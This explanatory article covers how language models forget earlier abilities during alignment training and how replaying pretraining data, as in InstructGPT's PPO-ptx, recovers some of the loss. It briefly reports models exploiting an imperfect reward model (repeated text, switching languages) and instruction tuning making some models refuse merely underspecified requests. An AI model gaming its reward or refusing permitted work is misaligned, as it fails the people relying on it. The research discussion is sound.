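# Mixing pretraining data and replay into alignment training

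## What do language models forget during alignment training, and what is replay?

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or word fragment) that could come next. Developers first pretrain the model on an enormous body of text, mostly from the web. In later stages, together called alignment training, they use far smaller collections to make it follow instructions and answer in ways people prefer. Alignment training can make a model more helpful in conversation but worse at things it could do before, a loss researchers call forgetting. One of the oldest remedies is replay, also known as rehearsal, which means training on some of the earlier data, or on a stand-in for it, while the model learns something new.

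### The stages of training

Pretraining scores the model on each token of a text by the probability it gave to the token that really came next:

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Here $x_1,\dots,x_T$ are the tokens and $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, or parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. To lower this next-token loss, gradient descent computes from a small batch of text which way to move each weight, moves all the weights slightly, and repeats. The result is a base model, which mostly just continues text. In an example from Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a base model given a question about the capital of France may continue with the same question about Germany and Italy.

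Supervised fine-tuning, or instruction tuning, teaches the model to answer. Developers collect instructions paired with good responses and train on them with the same next-token loss as in pretraining, usually counting only the response tokens. InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 model that became the template for much later work, used about 10,000 examples, according to Lambert.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then works on whole responses. People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learns from their choices to give any response a single score. The language model writes responses to a fresh set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable. Because the score only approximates what people want, a model that chases it too far can end up producing repeated text or switching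 languages mid-answer. Most implementations therefore subtract a KL penalty (after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far two probability distributions lie apart):

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

In this objective, $x$ is a prompt, $\pi_\theta$ the model in training, $y$ its response, $r$ the reward, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ a frozen reference model, typically the instruction-tuned one. A larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to its starting point. But the penalty measures drift only on the prompts in the reinforcement learning set, so it does not directly penalize changes in how the model handles other text, such as a news article or a page of French. InstructGPT's variant of the method, PPO-ptx, added next-token training on pretraining text to each update for a similar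 reason.

Newer recipes change the steps. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model directly on preference pairs, without a reward model. Reasoning models get reinforcement learning in which a checker marks answers right or wrong. Leading models now go through many such rounds of training, and each one can cause more forgetting.

### Why new training changes old answers

Forgetting here means a drop in performance on earlier data or tasks caused by training on new data. *Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition that counts any change in the model's outputs on old data, even an improvement. The stricter definition is useful for designing remedies because performance on old data cannot fall if the outputs on it don't change. The alignment tax is the capability a model loses through alignment training. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax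 of RLHF* (Lin and colleagues, 2023) reports a pronounced alignment tax on standard language tasks after RLHF on OpenLLaMA-3B, an open model with three billion parameters.

The cause lies in how networks store what they learn. A single shared set of weights serves every task, and a step on new data moves those weights in whatever direction lowers the new loss. For a step of size $\eta$, the loss on old data changes by roughly

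$$\Delta L_{\mathrm{old}} \approx -\eta\,\nabla L_{\mathrm{old}}\cdot\nabla L_{\mathrm{new}}$$

where $\nabla$ marks the gradient, the direction of steepest increase. When the two gradients point broadly the same way, learning the new material improves the old as well. When they conflict, the old loss rises, and nothing in the update detects it. A model that has already converged on the old data is worse placed still: its old gradient is close to zero, so the helpful first-order effect has gone, and what remains is the curvature of the loss, which around a minimum can only push the old loss up.

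*Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999), a review of the first decade of research on the problem, describes a 1989 experiment by the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen. They taught a small neural network the 17 single-digit sums that involve the number one, then the 17 that involve two. After five rounds of practice on the twos, the network's accuracy on the ones had fallen from 100% to 20%. It was 1% after ten rounds and zero after 15. People who learn a second list of word pairs also forget the first, but gradually, so researchers called the network's forgetting catastrophic.

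Marek and colleagues ran a similar experiment more recently. They trained a language model of 2 million parameters on four tasks in turn, all on three-digit numbers: addition, reversing digits, sorting digits, and addition modulo 1000 (which keeps only the last three digits of the sum). Each problem was a short string of tokens that began with the name of its task. With ordinary training, accuracy on every earlier task collapsed as the model learned the next one. In a second run, they froze a copy of the model before each new task, had the copy generate examples of the earlier tasks, and mixed these into the training data. The model then kept all four skills.

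The same network could hold all the tasks in the second run, so a lack of capacity did not cause the collapse in the first. The tasks also did not conflict, because the first token always identified the task. The first run lacked a loss term that rose when performance on the old tasks got worse. This is a toy experiment with clear boundaries between tasks and very little to remember, so it cannot show how well the fix would work in a model trained on much of the web.

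French describes a stability–plasticity problem: a memory system should respond to new input without losing what it has already stored. Marek and colleagues argue that the conflict is not inherent, and depends on whether the training objective contains a signal to retain the old data and whether the model has spare capacity. Methods without such a signal do seem to face a trade-off. In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) adapted mid-sized models to legal work and tried two ways of limiting the change: blending the new weights with the original ones, and LoRA, which confines training to a small add-on to the weights. With both methods, the more legal skill the models kept, the more they forgot elsewhere.

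### What models lose

How much models forget depends heavily on how they are trained and what is measured. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2023) reported some of the earlier and more pessimistic results in *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models*. They fine-tuned open models of roughly 1 to 7 billion parameters on five narrow tasks in succession, including text simplification and headline writing. On a broad test of academic knowledge, BLOOMZ-7.1b fell from 33.1% to 25.6% and LLaMA-7b from 37.3% to 24.1%. The test has four options per question, so both models ended at about the 25% expected from guessing. BLOOMZ's reading comprehension score fell from 48.8% to 33.1%.

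Commercial developers do not usually train that way, on one narrow task at a time with nothing else in the mix. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, compared almost 30 pairs of released models before and after various kinds of further training. They scored forgetting question by question, as the share of items a model answered correctly before and wrongly after. An average hides this, because a model that loses one fact and gains another shows no change. Guessing muddies the count, so they subtracted the flips that luck alone would produce. With $k$ options and accuracies $\bar a^{\mathrm{pre}}$ and $\bar a^{\mathrm{post}}$, that is

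$$F_{\mathrm{chance}} = \frac{1-\bar a^{\mathrm{pre}}}{k-1}\,\big(1-\bar a^{\mathrm{post}}\big)$$

A model that scores 60% both times on four-option questions would, on this reckoning, appear to forget about 5% of the items through luck.

After the correction, instruction tuning caused low to moderate forgetting, with spikes on questions about culture and general knowledge, and sizeable gains in mathematics. Reasoning training that started from base models followed a similar pattern with larger gains. Models that were then trained on narrow coding data did worse, partly because some put their answers inside Python code, where the scoring script could not find them. More generally, a wrong answer after training may mean that the model has lost the knowledge, or only that the usual prompt no longer brings it out.

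Tests of knowledge also miss much of what models forget. Thede and colleagues define forgetting as any systematic drift that harms a model's abilities, default behaviour or reliability, and they measured it on 28 benchmarks. After training on legal data, the 80-billion-parameter Qwen 3 Next improved by less than 1% on standard tests of knowledge and instruction following, but its multilingual robustness fell by 16.4%. Some of the drift affected behaviour learned in earlier alignment training. Llama models refused unsafe requests somewhat less often after DPO, while instruction tuning made Gemma models much more likely to refuse requests that merely lacked detail. Not every change is clearly a loss, since a law firm may prefer the shorter answers that the framework scores as a decline in verbosity.

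Supervised fine-tuning seems to cause the most forgetting in that study. Under matched conditions, it reduced performance by an average of 12.7% across capabilities, against less than 3% for DPO. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen et al., 2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on models of up to 8 billion parameters. Lambert summarises the result as similar gains on the new task with much less forgetting under reinforcement learning. A plausible reason is that reinforcement learning trains the model on responses it wrote itself, whereas fine-tuning trains it on text it might never have produced. Harmon and colleagues, however, saw no great difference between the two methods in released reasoning models. Their comparison is closer to practice but much less controlled, since those models also differ in data and scale, so the controlled experiments probably deserve more weight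 here.

### What replay involves

By the early 1990s, not long after forgetting was first described, several researchers had tried mixing previously learned items in with new ones. French reports that every scheme for choosing the old items reduced forgetting. In 1995 Anthony Robins addressed the case where the old items are no longer available. He fed random inputs to the trained network, recorded its outputs, and used these "pseudopatterns" as substitute examples. They worked, though not as well as the originals. Language models make this approach easier because they are trained to predict text, so they can write realistic examples instead of relying on random inputs.

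Replay now covers several different practices. Developers can store a fixed set of earlier examples, called a replay buffer, and train on it again. They can also go back to the original source and draw text the model has never seen. Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, call this distributional replay. It suits web text, which is so plentiful that developers don't need to reuse pages. When the original data is secret or lost, they can use a similar public dataset or have the model generate its own data, as in the four-task experiment. With a small buffer, the model may memorise the stored examples without keeping the wider skill they represent, a risk that fresh text avoids.

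Developers normally choose replay data according to which earlier stage of training is at risk. Pretraining text should protect general knowledge and command of language. Examples from earlier instruction tasks protect the ability to follow instructions, and examples of harmful requests with suitable refusals protect safety behaviour. Kotha and Liang replayed web-style text when they taught a Llama base model more Basque, but general instruction data when they taught an instruction-tuned Llama to navigate websites. The amount of replay is usually given as a replay fraction, the share of training steps or examples that comes from the earlier data. If the quantity of new data stays fixed, a replay fraction of $\rho$ multiplies the number of steps by $1/(1-\rho)$, so devoting half of training to replay doubles its length.

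There is also a choice of loss for the replayed data. In the formulation of Marek and colleagues the total is

$$L_{\mathrm{total}} = L_{\mathrm{new}} + \lambda L_{\mathrm{replay}}$$

with $\lambda$ setting how heavily the old data counts. The simplest replay loss is the next-token loss from pretraining, which rewards the model for predicting the replayed text. The alternative is a KL loss that rewards it for giving the same probabilities as the old model at every position in that text. Suppose the old model, after the words "the weather today is", gave "sunny" a probability of 50% and "cold" 30%, and the replayed sentence happens to continue with "cold". The next-token loss pushes "cold" upwards from 30%. The KL loss pulls both words back towards their old values, and exerts no pull at all if they have not moved.

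When the old model itself wrote the replayed text, the two losses agree on average. Writing $p_{\mathrm{old}}$ for its distribution over texts, the divergence is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_{\mathrm{old}}\,\|\,p_\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\mathrm{old}}}\big[\log p_{\mathrm{old}}(x) - \log p_\theta(x)\big]$$

and the first term does not depend on the weights in training, which leaves only the next-token loss on the old model's samples. The KL version is less noisy, since it uses the old model's full set of probabilities where the next-token loss sees a single sampled word, but it obliges developers to keep the old model and run it on the replayed text. On text from anywhere else the losses part company. Marek and colleagues taught a one-billion-parameter Llama model to write Verilog, a language for designing chips, while replaying another developer's pretraining data. The KL loss almost eliminated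 forgetting. The next-token loss made it worse than no replay at all, probably because the model was now learning a second unfamiliar body of text.

This KL loss is easy to confuse with the KL penalty in RLHF, because both compare the model in training with an older version of itself. The RLHF penalty uses the model's new responses to the reinforcement learning prompts, and grows when the model favours text that was unlikely under the reference model. The replay loss is measured on the earlier data, and increases if the model gives less probability to text that the old model gave high probability. A developer can use either alone, or combine the RLHF penalty with a next-token loss on the old data, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT.

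## How did InstructGPT mix pretraining data into RLHF, and what did it recover?

The practice of mixing pretraining text into RLHF dates from InstructGPT, which OpenAI announced in January 2022. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) started with GPT-3, a family of base models, and trained versions with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters to follow instructions. About 40 contractors wrote example responses and ranked responses from the models. Reinforcement learning then used roughly 31,000 prompts that customers had typed into a web page for trying out earlier versions.

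In the first experiments, reinforcement learning made the models worse than GPT-3 at several public benchmarks, including SQuADv2 and DROP, which both ask questions about a passage. OpenAI wrote in its public announcement, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), that people are less likely to adopt an alignment technique that makes a model worse at tasks they need. To counter the decline, during reinforcement learning OpenAI also trained the models on text from GPT-3's original training data, using ordinary next-token prediction. Customers at the time were using models trained with a slightly different procedure, so the published recipe and scores describe only the research models.

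### The objective

The training maximises

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\pi_\theta}}\Big[\,r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y\mid x)}\Big]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{d\sim D_{\mathrm{pretrain}}}\big[\log\pi_\theta(d)\big]$$

The first average runs over customer prompts $x$ and the responses $y$ that the current model $\pi_\theta$ writes to them, and $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score. The reward model learns from comparisons, so the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt gives the predicted log odds that a labeller will prefer one to the other. If one response scores a point higher, labellers should prefer it about 73% of the time. OpenAI shifted the scores so that the contractors' demonstrations averaged zero.

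The logarithm of the ratio is the KL penalty for a single response, and the frozen reference, $\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}$, is the model after supervised fine-tuning. OpenAI set $\beta$ to 0.02. At that value, a response that has become twice as probable since supervised fine-tuning loses only $0.02 \times \log 2$, or about 0.014 points of reward.

The last term is the pretraining mix, where $d$ is a piece of text from GPT-3's pretraining data. $\log\pi_\theta(d)$ is the sum of its tokens' log probabilities, so raising it is the same as lowering the next-token loss. The pretraining loss coefficient $\gamma$ sets the term's weight. Ouyang and colleagues use "PPO" for models trained with $\gamma = 0$ and "PPO-ptx" for models trained with the pretraining term. The name InstructGPT normally refers to PPO-ptx.

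Lambert describes the extra term as an additional reward for giving high probability to a set of documents. This description fits the formula, but the documents contribute an ordinary supervised gradient. The reward model never scores them, and the language model writes nothing in response to them.

### One update, step by step

InstructGPT's RLHF used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a general reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how much the model can change in one round. Each round began with 512 customer prompts. The current model wrote one response to each, and a reward model scored the responses. The reward model had 6 billion parameters regardless of the size of the language model being trained. A prompt with its response and score is called an episode. Another network, the value function, started as a copy of the reward model and predicted the reward to expect at each point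 in the response. The advantage $A_t$ of token $t$ is the actual reward minus the predicted reward.

PPO makes tokens with a positive advantage more probable and tokens with a negative one less probable. With $\rho_t$ as the ratio of a token's new probability to its probability when the model wrote it, the quantity to maximise is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,0.8,\,1.2)\,A_t\big)\big]$$

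The clipping removes any benefit from moving a token's probability more than 20% in the favoured direction before the next round of sampling.

The training code then split the 512 episodes at random into eight minibatches of 64 and used each one once. OpenAI used eight pretraining examples per episode, so a minibatch of 64 episodes brought 512 pretraining examples with it, drawn at random from GPT-3's training set. The code computed the PPO gradient on the episodes, then the next-token gradient on the pretraining examples, and added both to the same buffer, with the second multiplied by 27.8:

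$$g = g_{\mathrm{PPO}}\,(64\ \text{episodes}) + 27.8\; g_{\mathrm{pretrain}}\,(512\ \text{examples})$$

InstructGPT's training summed the reward and pretraining gradients before updating the weights. Where following the reward gradient would have raised the pretraining loss, the two gradients partly cancelled.

If the code averages each gradient over its own examples, as the formula implies, a coefficient of 27.8 gives a single pretraining example $27.8/8 \approx 3.5$ times the weight of a single episode. This ratio does not measure how much each term affects the update, because the gradients also differ in size. GPT-3 had already trained at length on this kind of text, so its next-token gradient was probably small to begin with. The right coefficient also depends on how a codebase scales its losses, and there is no reason to expect 27.8 to suit another one.

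The whole run covered 256,000 episodes in 500 rounds, with 4,000 updates, and used each customer prompt about eight times. The model also trained on about 2 million pretraining examples. These contained at most about 4 billion tokens, since the model's window held roughly 2,000 tokens. That is consistent with OpenAI's statement that the alignment procedure used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining. For the largest model, PPO-ptx took 60 petaflop/s-days of computing (one is a day of computing at a thousand trillion operations per second), compared with 4.9 for supervised fine-tuning and 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3.

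### Replay in the supervised stage

Before reinforcement learning, OpenAI trained GPT-3 for two passes over the demonstrations with 10% pretraining data mixed in. It tried several learning rates and picked the one that gave low loss on both held-out demonstrations and held-out pretraining text. The resulting model was the starting point for reinforcement learning and also served as $\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}$ in the KL penalty.

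The evidence for using 10% pretraining data in the supervised stage is weak. Ouyang and colleagues trained starting models with 0%, 10% and 50% pretraining data for one or two passes, ran reinforcement learning from them, and had people rate the results. Only the 10% setting stood out, but the final models did not seem sensitive to the choice. Because the comparison used human ratings rather than benchmark scores, it does not show how much replay the supervised stage needs to prevent forgetting.

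### What the 175-billion-parameter model lost and regained

Three of the benchmarks ask questions about a text. SQuADv2 includes some questions that the paragraph does not answer, DROP requires counting or comparing facts in a passage, and QuAC asks a series of linked questions about one text. All three are scored by F1, which combines the share of the model's answer that matches the reference with the share of the reference that the answer covers. HellaSwag is scored by the percentage of times the model picks the most sensible continuation of a short description. French-to-English translation is scored by BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation. The few-shot version of each test includes a handful of solved examples in the prompt, and the zero-shot version includes none.

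| Test (175 billion parameters) | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2, few-shot | 69.75 | 65.90 | 51.95 | 69.93 |
| SQuADv2, zero-shot | 64.30 | 57.67 | 43.68 | 59.85 |
| DROP, few-shot | 35.27 | 35.85 | 27.78 | 33.34 |
| DROP, zero-shot | 27.53 | 15.79 | 13.08 | 15.23 |
| QuAC, few-shot | 45.38 | 48.77 | 36.00 | 46.99 |
| HellaSwag, few-shot | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
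| HellaSwag, zero-shot | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
| French to English, few-shot | 39.93 | 35.07 | 26.58 | 36.76 |
| French to English, zero-shot | 38.92 | 36.90 | 24.16 | 34.28 |

The SFT column shows a separate baseline, which OpenAI trained on the demonstrations for 16 passes. Reinforcement learning started from a different model, trained for two passes with 10% pretraining data. The gap between SFT and PPO is therefore only a rough guide to what reinforcement learning did. The PPO model had also already had some replay in its supervised stage, yet its performance still fell heavily.

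In few-shot tests, the largest model lost 17.8 points on SQuADv2 and a third of its French translation score when the reinforcement learning stage included no pretraining data. Adding the data recovered all of the loss on SQuADv2 and QuAC and about three quarters on DROP and French translation. It hardly changed labellers' preferences between the models' responses to customers' prompts.

HellaSwag scores rose above GPT-3's level at all three model sizes. A plausible reason is that the evaluation takes the option with the highest average log probability per token as the model's answer, so it measures almost exactly what the next-token loss improves. Reading comprehension depends on producing a short answer in a particular form, which random web text trains only indirectly.

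The zero-shot results are much weaker. The DROP score fell from 27.53 to 13.08 under plain PPO, and the pretraining mix raised it only to 15.23, recovering 15% of the loss. The mix did even less in the smaller models. The 6-billion-parameter model's zero-shot SQuADv2 score fell from 58.66 to 47.42 with PPO and was 47.23 with the mix. Its zero-shot DROP score fell from 19.96 to 12.34 with PPO and was lower still with the mix, at 10.64. The paper's summary describes the regressions on public datasets as minimal, which fits the largest model's few-shot scores far better than these zero-shot scores.

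Part of the zero-shot loss on DROP may not be a loss of ability. The SFT baseline dropped to 15.79 without examples in the prompt, yet slightly outscored GPT-3 with them. So the supervised model could evidently still work out the answers, but perhaps no longer gave them in the expected form by default. In one DROP item, the passage lists a city's age groups, the question is which had the second most people, and the reference answer is "25 to 44". A model that replies "The age group with the second most people was 25 to 44" is correct, but only 3 of its 12 words match, so its F1 on a plain word count is 0.4. If that is what happened, the pretraining mix could do little to help, since it contains no signal about how to answer a bare question. But answer format does not explain everything, because the plain PPO model also lost 7.5 points on few-shot DROP, where the solved examples demonstrate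 the format.

Alignment training also raised some scores, and mixing in pretraining data did not undo the gains. On RTE, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, the 175-billion-parameter models given examples in the prompt scored 61.4% for GPT-3, 71.1% for PPO and 76.5% for PPO-ptx.

OpenAI used SQuADv2 and DROP to choose the coefficient, so the recovery on those two may slightly overstate how well the method works. The recovery on French translation and QuAC, which OpenAI did not use to choose the coefficient, is better evidence that the method protects skills it wasn't tuned for.

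### How much weight and how much data

Ouyang and colleagues did most of their tuning on the 1.3-billion-parameter model, which took the least compute to train. Setting the pretraining coefficient $\gamma$ to 20 or more recovered the performance lost on SQuADv2 and DROP, though the value needed differed between the two tasks. Higher values lowered the reward on held-out prompts, but human ratings did not seem to depend on the exact value. The researchers settled on 27.8, which appeared to work at all three model sizes.

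The number of pretraining examples per episode is a separate choice from their weight. A minibatch of $n$ examples gives only an estimate of the true pretraining gradient, and if $\sigma$ is the spread between individual examples, the noise in the scaled estimate is about

$$\gamma\,\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}$$

A large $\gamma$ therefore multiplies the noise along with the signal, and using more pretraining examples per episode reduces the noise. With four examples per episode and $\gamma$ unchanged, the loss on pretraining text often rose throughout the run, even though the replay was meant to lower it. Going from four to eight cuts the noise by about 30%, and going from eight to 32 halves it. Preliminary runs with 32 earned better human ratings but took several times as long, so OpenAI chose eight as a compromise.

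With eight pretraining examples per episode, training took twice as long as without the mix. The replay fraction by count was 89%, which would make a supervised training run nine times as long. The slowdown is smaller in reinforcement learning because each episode takes much more computation than a pretraining example. The model has to write each response token by token, and the reward model, the reference model and the value function all have to process it. A pretraining example needs only one forward and one backward pass through the language model. These figures imply that the 512 pretraining examples in a minibatch took about as much time as the 64 episodes. If that time grows in proportion to the number of examples, 32 per episode would make training take five times as long as plain PPO.

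Mixing in pretraining data also made training more stable. In a scan of learning rates on the two smaller models, every plain PPO run above about $8 \times 10^{-6}$ diverged. Runs with pretraining data were less sensitive to the learning rate, perhaps because the extra term resists large weight changes that affect predictions on ordinary text.

Mixing in pretraining data did not stop forgetting permanently. OpenAI trained the 1.3-billion-parameter model for 512,000 episodes, twice the usual length, with three random seeds. The model scored higher than GPT-3 on both SQuADv2 and DROP early in the run, but slightly lower on both by the end. Longer training did not help this model in other respects, so OpenAI had no reason to continue past 256,000 episodes. But a developer who needed a much longer run could not assume from this experiment that the same pretraining coefficient would preserve the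 old skills.

### Why a stronger KL penalty was not enough

The simplest alternative to the mix was a stronger KL penalty. Ouyang and colleagues set $\gamma$ to zero in the 1.3-billion-parameter model and raised $\beta$ in steps to 2.0, a hundred times its normal value. The scores on SQuADv2 and DROP never fully recovered, and the reward on held-out prompts fell sharply. At $\beta = 2.0$, the penalty subtracts 1.39 points from the reward of a response that has doubled in probability, so labellers would have to choose that response over the alternative 80% of the time to offset it. The sweep used GPT-3 as the reference model, and results were similar with the supervised model, which rules out the possibility that the scores stayed low because the reference had already lost performance on these tasks.

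The KL penalty fails because it measures drift only on the reinforcement learning prompts. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), a paper on the limits of KL penalties, defines the divergence as an average over the states that the model's own outputs reach. Two models that respond identically to every customer prompt therefore have a divergence of zero, even if one of them can no longer read French. InstructGPT's prompts were over 96% English. Nearly half were requests for open-ended writing, and under 3% were questions about a supplied text. Half were 62 tokens or shorter, too short to contain a passage like those in SQuADv2. Translation and answering questions about a passage were among the abilities that plain PPO damaged most.

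Because all tasks share the same weights, a stronger penalty does protect other text to some extent, by making the model change less overall. A simplified calculation shows why this is an expensive form of protection. Suppose that training can move the weights in several independent directions. In direction $i$, the reward rises at rate $g_i$, the outputs on customer prompts change with sensitivity $f_i$, and the loss on pretraining text rises with curvature $h_i$. If the model starts near the minimum of the pretraining loss, the best distance to move is

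$$\delta_i=\frac{g_i}{\beta f_i+\gamma h_i}$$

and the damage to old text is $\tfrac12 h_i\delta_i^2$. Take one direction that is useful and harmless ($g=1$, $f=1$, $h=0$) and another that brings little reward, barely affects customer prompts, and is ruinous for old text ($g=0.1$, $f=0.1$, $h=10$). With $\beta=1$ and no pretraining term, the weights move a distance of 1 in both directions, and the damage is 5. Raising $\beta$ to 100 cuts the damage to 0.0005, but it also cuts the movement in the useful direction to 0.01, so 99% of the reward disappears. Leaving $\beta$ at 1 and setting $\gamma=1$ cuts the damage by the same amount and leaves the useful direction untouched.

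Real networks do not divide up so neatly, but the ablation shows the same pattern. The strong penalty lowered reward and still failed to restore the benchmarks, while the pretraining term restored them with a small loss of reward. In the formula, $\delta_i$ shrinks as $\gamma$ grows but does not reach zero, which would explain why the mix reduces forgetting without eliminating it.

OpenAI compared a KL penalty on customer prompts with a next-token loss on pretraining text, so the difference in results could come from the form of the loss rather than the choice of text. In *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024) tested the choice of data separately in game-playing and robotic agents. They applied the same KL loss against the pretrained agent either to situations the agent met during the new training or to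 stored situations from its pretraining. In one task, a simulated robot arm already knew how to do the last two of four jobs in a sequence and had to learn the first two. With ordinary fine-tuning, it forgot the later jobs before it was good enough at the earlier ones to reach them. With the KL loss on stored situations, it completed all four jobs 80% of the time. The KL loss on current situations failed completely, partly because it tied the agent to its old, incompetent behaviour on the first two jobs.

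In the video game NetHack, however, the KL loss on current situations worked best, and both versions beat the previous neural-network record of about 5,000 points. The pretrained agent had been trained to imitate an expert player and already behaved sensibly in the situations it met, so staying close to its old behaviour helped in almost all of them. InstructGPT is closer to the robot arm, because its reinforcement learning was meant to change how the model responded to customers, while the skills it risked losing were for handling text that customers rarely sent.

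Later work on language models gives a mixed picture of the KL penalty. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found that the KL divergence from the original model, measured only on the new task, predicted forgetting elsewhere well. It accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-classification network and 71% in language models with 3 billion parameters. Shared weights make divergence on the new prompts and changes on other text move together, as the simplified calculation would suggest. This explains the apparent conflict with the argument that divergence on the new prompts carries no information about other text. But a correlation across many training runs does not mean that a developer can force the divergence down with a penalty and keep the new skill.

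*Retaining by Doing* ran reinforcement learning on Llama and Qwen models with and without the KL penalty. The tradeoff between learning new skills and forgetting old ones was about the same either way, except when Llama models trained on instruction following. This agrees with OpenAI's finding that the KL penalty is not what preserves old abilities. But this was a gentler test than InstructGPT's, because the models had already been instruction-tuned, the rewards came from checking answers, and most runs forgot very little with or without a penalty. InstructGPT's reinforcement learning against a learned reward model caused far more forgetting.

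InstructGPT still needed some KL penalty even with pretraining data mixed in. Human ratings were best with $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.02, and poor at both 0 and 2. Some large-scale training now omits the penalty, as *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes. One of its examples used rule-based rewards to train reasoning. These rewards are harder to exploit than a learned model of human preferences, so that example's success without a penalty does not show that InstructGPT could have omitted it.

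## How has the pretraining mix compared with other remedies since InstructGPT?

OpenAI tested its pretraining mix against one alternative, a stronger KL penalty. Lin and colleagues later compared more remedies in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, and on most of their benchmarks replay did worse than a simpler method that needs no earlier data. Several developers adopted the mix in 2023 and 2024, often in a modified form, but it now seems rare in published recipes.

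### Replay against weight averaging

Lin and colleagues chose OpenLLaMA-3B partly because its pretraining data is public, which let them replay text the model had trained on. They instruction-tuned it on ShareGPT, a set of chatbot conversations, then ran RLHF on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. Most of their experiments used rejection sampling fine-tuning instead of PPO. In each round, the language model generates 32 responses to each of 2,048 prompts, a reward model picks the best one for each prompt, and the language model trains on those responses with the ordinary next-token loss.

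They measured the alignment tax as the drop from the instruction-tuned model's scores on reading comprehension (SQuAD and DROP), French-to-English translation, and a group of tests they called common sense (ARC, RACE and PIQA). As the reward rose, reading and translation scores kept falling. Common sense scores rose at first and fell later, so a developer who stopped early and ran only those tests would have seen no tax.

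The replay runs added random pretraining text to each batch. They controlled its weight through the amount of text, without multiplying the loss, and used 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 times as much replayed data as RLHF data. The largest setting is a replay fraction of 80%, compared with InstructGPT's 89%.

They also tried seven other remedies:

- Weight averaging sets every weight to $(1-\alpha)\theta_0+\alpha\theta$, a blend of its values before RLHF ($\theta_0$) and after it ($\theta$).
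- Early stopping ends RLHF before the old scores fall too far.
- A weight penalty charges the model for moving its weights away from $\theta_0$.
- LoRA trains only a small add-on to the weights.
- Knowledge distillation penalises differences between the model's outputs and those of the instruction-tuned model.
- Stochastic moving averaging blends older and newer weights during training.
- The KL penalty took strengths of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2, in runs with PPO.

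All of these reduced forgetting but lowered reward somewhat. Weight averaging gave a better trade-off than nearly every other method. Replay beat it on reading comprehension but did worse on common sense and translation. Lin and colleagues plotted benchmark scores against reward but did not tabulate them, so the ranking is clearer than the margins. They compared replay directly only with averaging, so its rank among the other remedies is uncertain.

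They attribute replay's weak results to poor coverage. The replayed text was a tiny sample of OpenLLaMA's 1.2 trillion pretraining tokens, so it may have contained almost nothing relevant to some abilities. They put the share at 0.03% in one place and 0.01% in another. The 0.03% figure fits 400 million replayed tokens. If 400 million is instead the amount of RLHF data, replaying four times as much comes to 0.13%.

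That account fits translation better than common sense, since a mostly English corpus contains little French but ordinary web text is full of commonsense knowledge. A random sample can also be useful without covering the corpus, because a small sample only makes the gradient noisier. InstructGPT's mix, which contained at most about 4 billion tokens, recovered three quarters of the few-shot performance the largest model had lost in French translation. The two results could differ because of model size, the heavier weight OpenAI put on replay, or the training algorithm.

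Averaging has a practical advantage over replay even where the scores are close. A developer can train once, then test several values of $\alpha$ and keep the best, whereas each replay setting needs its own training run and access to the pretraining data. Lin and colleagues could also try averaging on Zephyr-7B, built on Mistral-7B, without Mistral's pretraining data.

They explain why averaging works with a simplified model in which two networks solve related tasks using partly different features. The averaged network can use both sets of features, so it fails less often. This helps only where the tasks share a feature space, which is most likely in the early layers. In their experiments, averaging only the first eight of OpenLLaMA's 26 layers improved both the reward and the language scores. Choosing a separate averaging ratio for each third of the network then gave a better trade-off than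 using one ratio throughout.

### What the mix did in a second PPO study

Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, tested the mix in PPO with the same combined objective as InstructGPT. They measured language skills on C-Eval, a Chinese exam of about 13,000 multiple-choice questions in 52 subjects. PPO lowered the score of their Chinese model, and adding pretraining data made the drop smaller. They show the sizes of these drops only in a bar chart.

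Zheng and colleagues do not compare reward with and without pretraining data mixed in. Human raters preferred their PPO models to the instruction-tuned ones. On harmful English prompts, for example, the PPO model won 62% of comparisons and the instruction-tuned model won 5%. But it is unclear whether the winning models were trained with the mix, because the paper lists the pretraining loss as part of PPO-max, its recommended recipe, yet its C-Eval chart shows PPO-max and PPO-ptx as separate models.

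Their work supports the argument that a KL penalty measures drift on the wrong text. With a penalty of 0.05, RLHF improved the responses while the divergence from the starting model stayed close to zero. In a separate experiment, C-Eval scores still fell after PPO. If the settings were similar in both experiments, the model got worse at the exam while hardly changing on the prompts where the penalty measured drift.

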